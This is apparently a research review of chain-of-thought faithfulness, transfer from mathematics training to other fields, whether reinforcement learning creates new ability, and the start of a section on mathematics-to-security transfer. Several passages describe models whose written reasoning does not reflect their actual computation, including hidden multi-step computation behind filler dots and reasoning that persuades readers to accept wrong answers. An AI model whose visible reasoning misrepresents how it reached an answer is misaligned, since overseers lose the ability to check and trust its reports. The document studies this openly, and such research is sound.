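A model's written reasoning often helps it reach the right answer, but it may not describe how the model got there. Suppose a model has to add 20, 80 and 160 and writes "20 + 80 = 100" before giving the total. Writing that line helps if it makes the model more likely to get the total right. The line describes the model's computation only if the model really added 20 and 80 and then used the 100. There is strong evidence that writing intermediate text can help, but much weaker evidence that the text describes the computation.

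### Why writing more lets a model compute more

A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer can process thousands of tokens in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many computations can build on one another before the model outputs a token. The model can then read that token back in at the bottom layer and use it in another pass through the layers.

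Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use $T$ written tokens to carry out any computation of $T$ elementary logic operations. In their construction, each token records the result of one operation, and the model looks up earlier results when it needs them. They also trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. The models did well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

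The theorem shows what some setting of the weights could compute, not what training will find. The claim that such tasks are out of reach without written steps also rests partly on an unproved, though widely believed, conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a limit that needs no conjecture. It applies to a transformer with $L$ layers and a prompt of $n$ tokens when

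$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where the left side is the number of attention heads times their size and numerical precision. For one layer and a million tokens, the right side is only about 2.4. Any real model is far above that, so the practical case for written steps depends on experiments.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to track an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Without writing anything, two-layer models could track about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give.

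Full-sized models also depended on their written steps but were much less reliable. Qwen3-32B was given the same problem in words, with a list of what each rotation did to each orientation. It was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler in place of its reasoning, it was never right more than 3% of the time.

He and colleagues then let four open models finish their reasoning on mathematics problems, replaced that reasoning with filler, and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 82 points. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500. Some of those answers may have come from memory, since older Qwen models had memorized much of MATH-500.

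Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but their order may still have mattered while the model was writing them. The finished text usually contains the answer, so the model only has to find it. When Qwen3-32B was given the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME, it got 33% of the problems right, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of them.

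### Dots in place of words

Intermediate text can help a model even when the text is meaningless. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that dots could replace a readable chain of thought under some conditions. In an early experiment cited by Li and colleagues, however, prompting a model to write dots before its answer did not help.

Each filler dot gives the model another position where it can compute in parallel. This could help it search a list for three numbers that add up to zero, by checking many combinations at once. But a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. That is why filler dots didn't help with long series of rotations.

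*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that much larger models can also do multi-step reasoning when dots or counting sequences take the place of written steps. The researchers recovered intermediate values from the models' internal activity at those positions, so the models were doing computation that the visible text did not describe.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod et al., 2025) tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by training models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a record of the steps taken by A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The record lists every square A\* considers, so a program can check whether a model's version is valid.

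One group of models trained on mazes with the correct records. A second group trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but with records from other mazes. A third trained on the paths without any records. The small models had about 380 million parameters and trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes. The table shows the share of new mazes that each model solved.

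| Training examples | Small model, familiar type of maze | Small model, mazes with long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar type of maze | Qwen3-8B, mazes with long corridors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Swapped records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Irrelevant records helped the small models about as much as correct records did. This is strong evidence that intermediate text can improve accuracy without describing a valid solution. The extra positions may have let the models do more computation in parallel, as filler dots can.

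The results for Qwen3-8B are different. Compared with training on paths alone, swapped records gave no benefit, while correct records raised accuracy on mazes with long corridors by 21 points. But on cave-like mazes with loops, the model solved 61.5% after training on paths alone, 53.4% with correct records and 38.1% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues consider the Qwen3-8B results largely consistent with the others because training on swapped records raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3%, but training on paths alone did too.

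Even the small model trained on correct records had not really learned A\*. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths followed a valid record, so its text looked like a run of the algorithm. But it solved only 5 of 100 grids with open space between start and goal, which A\* would solve almost immediately. On many of these grids, it kept writing until it reached its output limit.

Reinforcement learning can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer, since it usually rewards only the answer. In one set of small models, it raised accuracy from 41% to 64%, while the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 89% to 52%. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) also describes Llama and Qwen models that learned to answer questions from examples with incorrect intermediate steps but correct final answers. These models outperformed models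 trained on correct steps.

### How many steps affect the answer?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in ordinary mathematical reasoning. The researchers, at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in a step and asked the model for its final answer straight away. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. A step's score was

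$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the probability that the model gave to its original answer. The researchers called a step "decorative" if its score was 0.005 or less, meaning that it moved the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were checks of earlier work, and a model could write a correct check but still give the wrong answer that the check should have ruled out.

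These percentages probably overstate how many steps are useless. If a model writes "20 + 80 = 100" and has to answer immediately, changing the 100 may have little effect on its answer, even though its next step would have used that number. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal pathways, and they found that later steps tended to score higher.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished reasoning preserved most of the accuracy. But the model may have needed those steps to write the ones that remained. Once it has written "100 + 160 = 260", for example, deleting the previous line does no harm. A better test is whether a model can learn not to write such steps. After training on 300 shortened examples, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction,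 but the new length is about 66% of the old one.) So around a third of the model's original text was unnecessary on these problems.

The share may be lower on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that individual steps should matter less when a problem is easy or appeared in training, because the model would reach the same answer anyway.

The results are consistent with those of He and colleagues. A model can depend heavily on its written reasoning as a whole even if many individual steps contribute little.

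### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University ran the maze experiments, explains the benefit of written reasoning through "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, intermediate text makes a suitable stored pattern easier to reach, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. For a problem $T$, the model learns to add some text $A$ such that

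$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

Nothing in this formula requires $A$ to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues present the idea as speculative.

The hypothesis predicts that irrelevant text can help, that accuracy will fall as problems become less like the training examples, and that the amount of text will depend more on familiarity than on difficulty. The small maze models mostly fit these predictions. The rank correlation between the length of their text and the amount of searching A\* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes and 0.02 on one unfamiliar type.

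Approximate retrieval should fail when an answer depends on a long series of exact results and no stored pattern resembles the whole solution. In the rotation task, for example, there are more than $10^{227}$ possible series of 128 rotations, so the small transformers could not have stored a solution to each one, yet they solved every test. They also needed their own notes, since they could only guess when filler replaced them.

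Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieves each step separately, since 60 orientations and 60 rotations give only 3,600 steps to remember. But the model would then be using its notes to carry each result to the next step, which is an algorithm, just as school addition is an algorithm built from 200 column steps. The hypothesis therefore needs to specify how large the retrieved patterns are. The rotation results count against it if the patterns are whole solutions, but if they can be single steps, it is compatible with almost any general procedure.

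Kambhampati also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because he thinks that is much harder than guessing. For serial problems, writing out the steps can be easier than guessing, since each step is simple and the model can't reach the answer without them. Extended reasoning also greatly increased the share of GPT-5's chess moves that were legal on random boards, which is hard to explain as retrieval of whole solutions.

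### Bubeck's and Mitchell's views

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects Kambhampati's account. Speaking about the unit distance proof, he told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He also thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than explaining away their successes.

The proof is good evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the model's text describes how it found the proof. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the reasoning. Kambhampati's experiments show that the text of small models trained on narrow tasks can fail to reflect their computation, but not how far this is true of a frontier model. He accepts that the new models achieve remarkable results, so his dispute with Bubeck is mainly about how they achieve them.

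Melanie Mitchell takes a position between Bubeck's and Kambhampati's. She says that written reasoning improves results, that it isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. This fits the experiments better than Bubeck's view or a strong version of Kambhampati's. She also thinks it matters whether a model is right for the right reason, because that affects whether people can trust it on problems whose answers they can't easily check.

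### What a plausible trace says about general skill

On its own, a plausible chain of thought is weak evidence of general skill. Training data contain many worked solutions, so a model can recite a memorized derivation along with its answer. It can also imitate a method without being able to use it elsewhere, as the maze model did with A\*. Such text easily persuades readers. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

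A model's written reasoning is better evidence that it reasons when the problem is new and a reader can check every step. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, and producing a valid one takes more than a fluent style. But mistakes in the written reasoning don't show that a model lacks skill, since the models trained on swapped records solved most familiar mazes after writing nonsense.

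Experiments that change the written reasoning provide better evidence. If altering an intermediate result changes the later steps and the answer accordingly, the model is using what it wrote. Even then, the skill may be narrow. The small transformers that tracked rotations clearly depended on what they had written, but they had learned only that task.

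## Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Training on mathematics can improve a language model's performance in other fields, but this depends heavily on the training method. Models that learn from their own attempts usually keep their other abilities and improve some of them, while models that imitate another model's solutions often get better at mathematics but much worse at everyday tasks such as following instructions. Researchers disagree about whether learning from its own attempts gives a model new skill or mainly makes its existing skill easier to use.

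### Why transfer is a better test than a high score

A language model can do well in the field it trained on by memorizing answers or learning templates for common problems. In the toy model of test scores, training on mathematics can raise $r$, the share of mathematics problems solved by recall, but it can't give the language model chemistry answers to recall. If chemistry scores also rise, the likely cause is a rise in $s$, the success rate on problems the language model can't recall.

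Transfer to other subjects is still imperfect evidence of general skill. Much of school chemistry is arithmetic, so a template learned from mathematics problems might work there. A model may also have learned something as simple as putting its final answer where the marking software searches for it.

The transfer from field A to field B is the change in a model's score on B:

$$T_{A \to B} = S_B(\text{after training on A}) - S_B(\text{before})$$

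This number is informative only if nothing else changes. Both versions must come from the same base model (one that has only been pretrained), and the extra training must contain only material from A and none of B's questions. Released models rarely meet these conditions, because their developers use different mixtures of data. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two studies, one comparing released models with their base models and one in which they trained models themselves on one field at a time.

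Even in a careful experiment, researchers can't test a model on a field that is entirely new to it. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues studied how well practice on puzzles transfers to mathematics. Their model saw no mathematics after pretraining, but it had almost certainly read plenty during pretraining. Such experiments measure how extra training in one field affects what a model already learned about another.

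### One set of problems, two training methods

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed study of transfer from mathematics, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation.

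Most of the surveyed models that were good at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size or design. But the models differed in many other ways, so the survey alone couldn't show that the training method was responsible.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, and the smaller model learned to imitate those with correct final answers. One version imitated long solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, and another imitated shorter ones. For reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer.

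The table shows average scores, calculated from the paper's results on individual tests. (The paper itself gives the reinforcement learning version an average of 60.0 on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitated long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
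| Imitated short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Training a model to imitate long solutions improved its mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but made it much worse at other tasks. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 69.2 to 42.3, compared with 70.0 after reinforcement learning. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6.

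Some of the damage may be superficial. The version trained to imitate long solutions scored 2.3 on HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented information. If the questions call for a yes or no, guessing would score about 50, so a score this low suggests the model often failed to give an answer the software could mark. A model can fail this way by writing too much before it answers, without having lost any knowledge.

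### The transferability index

Huan and colleagues summarize each result with a transferability index, which compares a model's gains elsewhere with its gains in mathematics. For each group of tests $g$, they average the relative gains:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b} \frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

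Here $R_b$ is the score on test $b$, and $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group. A positive index means that performance in the other group also improved.

After reinforcement learning, the four mathematics scores rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21% of their original values, an average of 176%. The scores on tasks needing little reasoning rose by 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 52%. Dividing the second average by the first and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about 29. For the version trained to imitate long solutions, the index is −41.

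The index depends heavily on tests where the base model did badly. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%. Without that test, the index would be about 5 instead of 29. Reinforcement learning clearly avoided the damage that imitation caused, but the evidence that it improved performance on these tasks is much weaker.

The index for other reasoning tasks has the same problem. The base model scored only 10.7 on ACPBench, a planning test, and every trained version scored above 65. That one test accounts for most of the index in all three cases. The paper gives an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitating long solutions, but recalculating from its individual scores gives about 84 and 86, so by this measure the two methods transferred about equally well. Their programming scores do differ, which the index doesn't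 show.

Another problem is that the index divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain exaggerates losses on other tasks. On tasks needing little reasoning, the version that imitated short solutions lost 45% on average, compared with 65% for the version that imitated long ones. The short-solution version still has the worse index, −250 compared with −41, only because it gained so little in mathematics.

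### On-policy and off-policy training

The original experiment varied both the source of the training text and the training method, so either could have caused the result. The imitating models learned to copy every token of another model's text, while the reinforcement learning model learned from rewards on its own text.

On-policy training uses text written by the current model, and off-policy training uses text from another source. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that off-policy training often takes the form of supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a stronger "teacher" model. But supervised training can also be on-policy. For example, the current model can write a solution, and a teacher can supply the probabilities that the model should have given to each token.

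In the 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, prepared for the machine learning conference ICML, Huan and colleagues separated the effect of on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, from the effect of learning from rewards. They concluded that on-policy training is the key to transfer between fields, whether the model learns from rewards or from supervision. This is more useful than finding only that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation, because it suggests what a developer could change.

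The prediction penalty is a plausible explanation. If a teacher's solution begins with "Hmm" and the learner gave that word a probability of 0.001, the penalty at that position is 6.9, ten times the penalty for a word with a probability of 0.5. Training therefore strongly penalizes differences in style as well as in mathematics. When the learner writes the text itself, most of the words are already likely, so training changes the learner less.

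*ROSS* (2026) provides some independent support for the view that on-policy text matters. It describes a method for supervised training on selected parts of a model's own attempts. After such training on mathematics, scores rose by 2.2 and 3.9 points on two programming tests and by 1.3 points on a test of following instructions. These gains are small, but this supervised training did not cause the losses seen in Huan's imitating models.

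*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that during supervised training on long solutions, performance in other fields first falls, then recovers and improves if training continues. Researchers who stop early may therefore mistake a temporary loss for a permanent one. The result also depends on the quality of the data and the ability of the base model. This doesn't overturn the finding about on-policy training, but it does mean that the claim that supervised fine-tuning memorizes is too simple.

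Reinforcement learning has also transferred better in other experiments. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The models improved on standard mathematics tests only during reinforcement learning. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped two small Qwen models with logic and programming.

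Training on one subject does not always improve performance on a similar one. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* separated ordinary computer code from code mixed with explanations in a large body of training data. Ordinary code made models better at programming but not at difficult mathematics. With a fixed training budget, it could also displace more useful mathematical text.

### How training changes a model's internal activity

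Huan and colleagues also measured representation drift, which is how far training moves a model's internal activity in response to the same text. The method has four steps:

1. Give the same questions to the base model and the trained model, and record the activity in every layer. This is a list of thousands of numbers for each question.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the activity varies most, so that two numbers can summarize each list.
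3. Average these pairs of numbers over the questions and then over the layers, which gives one central point for each model.
4. Measure the distance between the two points.

$$d = \lVert \mathbf{z}_{\text{trained}} - \mathbf{z}_{\text{base}} \rVert$$

A small distance means the model's average response to the questions has hardly moved along those two directions, though the model may still have changed in others. The table compares the average drift with the scores on tasks needing little reasoning.

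| Version of the model | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, tasks needing little reasoning | Average score on those tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| Imitated long solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Imitated short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

Huan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities because it makes the model drift less. The results for mathematics and other reasoning fit this explanation, but the results for the remaining tasks don't. On those tasks, the reinforcement learning version drifted almost as far as the version that imitated long solutions, yet its average score was 32 points higher. The version that imitated short solutions drifted three times as far as either, but scored better than the one that imitated long solutions. So this measure of drift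 doesn't explain which abilities a model loses.

The difference is clearer in the models' next-token predictions, which reinforcement learning changed much less than imitating short solutions did, especially outside mathematics. The researchers measured the change from the base model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. On IFEval, the divergence was 0.019 for reinforcement learning and 0.283 for imitating short solutions. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372.

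In one example, the researchers asked for an email to a boss announcing that the writer was quitting. They counted the tokens whose rank among the possible next tokens had changed since the base model. The reinforcement learning version's answer contained 14 of them. The version that imitated long solutions had 158, including six uses of "Wait", as well as "Maybe" and "Alternatively". It had learned to deliberate over mathematics problems and was now deliberating over an email. (Its answer may simply have been longer, which would account for some of the difference.)

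### Which component skills transfer?

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, divided reasoning into five component skills:

- calculation
- enumeration, or listing every possible case
- simulation, or following a process step by step
- retrieving facts
- diagnosis, or finding errors in reasoning

To find the top speed of a block on a spring, for example, a solver recalls the formula for energy, follows the block's motion, calculates the speed and checks the units. A score for the final answer alone doesn't show which of these steps the model is bad at.

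The researchers tested versions of Qwen3-14B-Base and two smaller models at several points during training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics kept the five skills fairly balanced in both mathematics and physics. Supervised fine-tuning often produced large gains in one skill, usually diagnosis or calculation, but simulation and enumeration could fall below the base model's level. The two methods changed a similar proportion of the model's weights, so the number of weights changed doesn't explain the difference.

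But neither method transferred strongly to tasks that need little reasoning. This agrees with Huan's results, where the index is about 5 once CoQA is left out. The two studies are not independent, since Maggie Huan worked on both and both trained the same base model.

### Transfer between generated puzzles

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested transfer with computer-generated problems. Their library contains more than 100 programs that each generate one type of problem and check the answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on one category of problems and then tested it on others.

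| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | +29.1 |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | +22.3 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% | +21.8 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% | +13.3 |
| Algebra | Algorithmic tasks | 13.5% | 20.7% | +7.2 |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | +0.8 |
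| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% | −2.3 |

These changes are in percentage points, although the paper labels them with a percent sign. Accuracy in algebra rose by 29.1 points, a relative increase of 122%.

The results are good evidence that training on other tasks can improve mathematical ability, but weaker evidence of the reverse, since training on algebra helped only modestly with algorithmic tasks and not at all with ARC-style puzzles. Transfer may depend more on what a task makes the model practise than on how closely the subjects are related. For example, algorithmic tasks make the model carry out many exact steps in a row, and that practice is also useful in algebra.

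Some of the increase in geometry accuracy from 0.8% to 23.2% may come from better formatting rather than better geometry. The training rewarded the model for putting answers in the right format. The reported accuracy leaves out that reward, but software can't mark an answer correct if it can't find it.

Training on generated mathematics problems also raised scores on ordinary tests unevenly. On MATH, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a similar-sized Llama model's rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. Qwen2.5 models had improved on part of this benchmark even when trained with random rewards, so some of Qwen's improvement may come from easier access to memorized solutions.

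### Weak generalization within mathematics

Two studies suggest that training on some mathematics problems doesn't necessarily help with others, even though training on puzzles can improve algebra.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can solve problems that differ from familiar ones in three ways, called exploratory, compositional and transformative. Suppose a model has learned to count the ways of arranging five books on a shelf. Counting the arrangements of nine books would be an exploratory problem. A compositional problem might combine counting with probability, which the model had learned separately. A transformative problem would require a different idea, such as an argument from symmetry, because counting case by case would be hopeless. Reinforcement learning helped mainly with harder versions of familiar problems. It helped much less with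 combining skills, and little or not at all with finding a new approach.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether ordinary tests can even detect weak generalization. They used reinforcement learning to train some models on a benchmark's training problems and others directly on its test problems. They then calculated how much the second group gained from having seen the test:

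$$\text{OPG} = \frac{S_{\text{trained on test}} - S_{\text{trained on training set}}}{S_{\text{trained on test}}}$$

With reinforcement learning, the two scores on MATH for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters were 74.00% and 74.04%, so seeing the test in advance made almost no difference. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the scores were 64.2% and 42.0%, a relative gap of 35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that success on unseen problems from the same benchmark is no longer a good measure of how well reinforcement learning generalizes.

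The lack of a gap could also be because reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, in which case practice on either set of problems should work equally well. The results on MATH support this explanation. The model scored 68.8% before training, 73.6% after training on a tenth of the training set, and 74.0% after training on all of it. But on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, a tenth of the training set produced only about a tenth of the gain, and half of the set produced most of it.

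Chen and colleagues divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems had trouble with hard ones. Their average scores across all five levels were nearly the same, which hid this difference. The researchers also report weak generalization to problems on different topics and to counterfactual problems, which change an assumption.

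These results are compatible with those from Reasoning Gym if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model general habits, such as working in small steps and checking its work. Such habits would help in many subjects, but they wouldn't give the model new methods, so they would do little for a problem that requires an idea the model doesn't have.

### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

In this form of training, a model can learn only from solutions that it manages to write. Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which has a model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. Attempt $i$ receives the score

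$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the better attempts more probable. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how some researchers infer from this that reinforcement learning can only bring out ability that is already there.

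To test this claim, researchers usually count how many problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts, a measure called pass@$k$. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on 20 others. After training, it has a 90% chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves about 8 problems and the trained model about 63. With 64 attempts, the base model solves nearly 80 and the trained model 70. Training has made the model far more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

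*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning often left pass@$k$ unchanged or lower when $k$ was large, while imitating a stronger teacher raised it. This complicates the advice to train on-policy, because a model's own text contains fewer new ideas than a teacher's, even though training on it disturbs existing abilities less.

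### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models, given enough attempts, already produced the reasoning that appeared in their answers after reinforcement learning. *NeuReasoner* (2026) summarizes this line of research as showing that a base model "is smarter than it appears". Comparing the written reasoning matters because a correct answer alone can be a guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

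*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts and was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not far beyond its ability before training. They are easy by current standards, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

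*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3, one such opening was the word "Alright". Two tokens can't teach a model mathematics, so this is strong evidence that the base model already had much of the ability. It also shows that a low score can greatly understate what a model can do.

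Base models can also check their work and go back to correct mistakes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning models mainly learn when to use these abilities. Its subtitle describes what training adds as "a few decisions the base model would not make". Huan's finding that reinforcement learning changed only a few of a model's word choices fits this view.

### Evidence that training adds something new

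Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University collected hard problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They report that reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve many of these problems when the rewards also covered intermediate steps. They conclude that the trained model had found strategies the original lacked. But 256 failures don't prove that the original model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

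Researchers can also look for changes inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. Reinforcement learning may have built these features from scratch, as the paper argues, but it may instead have trained the model to use features it already had.

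The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly. When training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, measured independently of format. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that this might happen because training first strengthens the choices that already look best, and only later strengthens promising ones that started with a low probability.

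*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that a model can build new solutions by getting better at the individual steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is

$$0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$$

If practice on simpler problems raises the model's success rate to 95% per step, its chance of completing all 20 steps becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The base model could already do every step, but the practice reduces the average number of attempts needed to find a solution from about a million to about three.

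Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as impossible rather than merely improbable. The survey of reward methods reaches the sensible compromise that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it.

### What each answer implies about general skill

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability, then pretraining gives models more general skill than their ordinary answers show. Practising mathematics would improve performance in other subjects by making the model use that skill more often. The gains should come quickly, as they did on MATH, and then level off once the model uses the skill reliably. To go much further, developers would have to improve pretraining or supply new ideas from a teacher.

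But training can also bring out memorized answers, as training with random rewards did for Qwen. The gains on Reasoning Gym's newly generated problems are therefore better evidence of existing general skill than gains on MATH.

If reinforcement learning creates ability, a pretrained model might be able to perform the separate steps but have little skill in combining them. Transfer from mathematics would then mean that a model can build a skill in one field and use it in another, and more training could keep extending that skill. The results from *OMEGA* are evidence against the optimistic form of this view, because the models gained little on problems that required a new approach.

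Both answers imply that the model has some skill after pretraining, since training can't reinforce successes that never occur. To test which answer better explains transfer, researchers could give a base model thousands of attempts at problems in another field, then train it on mathematics alone and repeat the test. If the trained model improves on problems the base model solved occasionally, the training made an existing ability easier to reach, but if the base model never came close to solving them, the model learned something new from the mathematics.

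## Do models trained on mathematics do better at security tasks?

Nobody seems to know, because as of October 2026 researchers don't appear to have published an experiment that tests a language model on computer security after training it on mathematics alone. The best models are good at both, but their developers also trained them on large amounts of code and gave them tools. The indirect evidence is about as consistent with a small amount of transfer from mathematics to security as with none.

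### What the claim says

The claim is that extra training on mathematics alone raises a base model's score on security tasks. This claim is stronger than saying that models good at mathematics also tend to be good at security, which could be true because developers trained those models on both.

Security tests include multiple-choice questions about standards, exercises in classifying reported software flaws, and capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must recover a hidden string. Algebra problems contain hardly any of the facts these tests require, so if practice in algebra helped, the most likely reason would be a skill that both fields use. Someone solving an equation may try a substitution, find that it makes things worse, and go back. Someone looking for a fault in a program also has to drop ideas that lead nowhere, while tracking what each variable contains and checking that a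 suspected fault is real. A gain in security would therefore be better evidence of general skill than a gain in chemistry, where much of the work is arithmetic.

Mathematics and security overlap in places. Cryptography relies heavily on number theory, and some security exercises are constraint problems, in which the solver has to find values that meet several conditions at once. Suppose a practice program accepts only a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The smallest positive answer is 38, and a student who knows nothing about computer security could find it. Training on mathematics should help with exercises like this even if it doesn't help with other security tasks, so a fair test has to score the two groups separately.

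### How close researchers have come to a direct test

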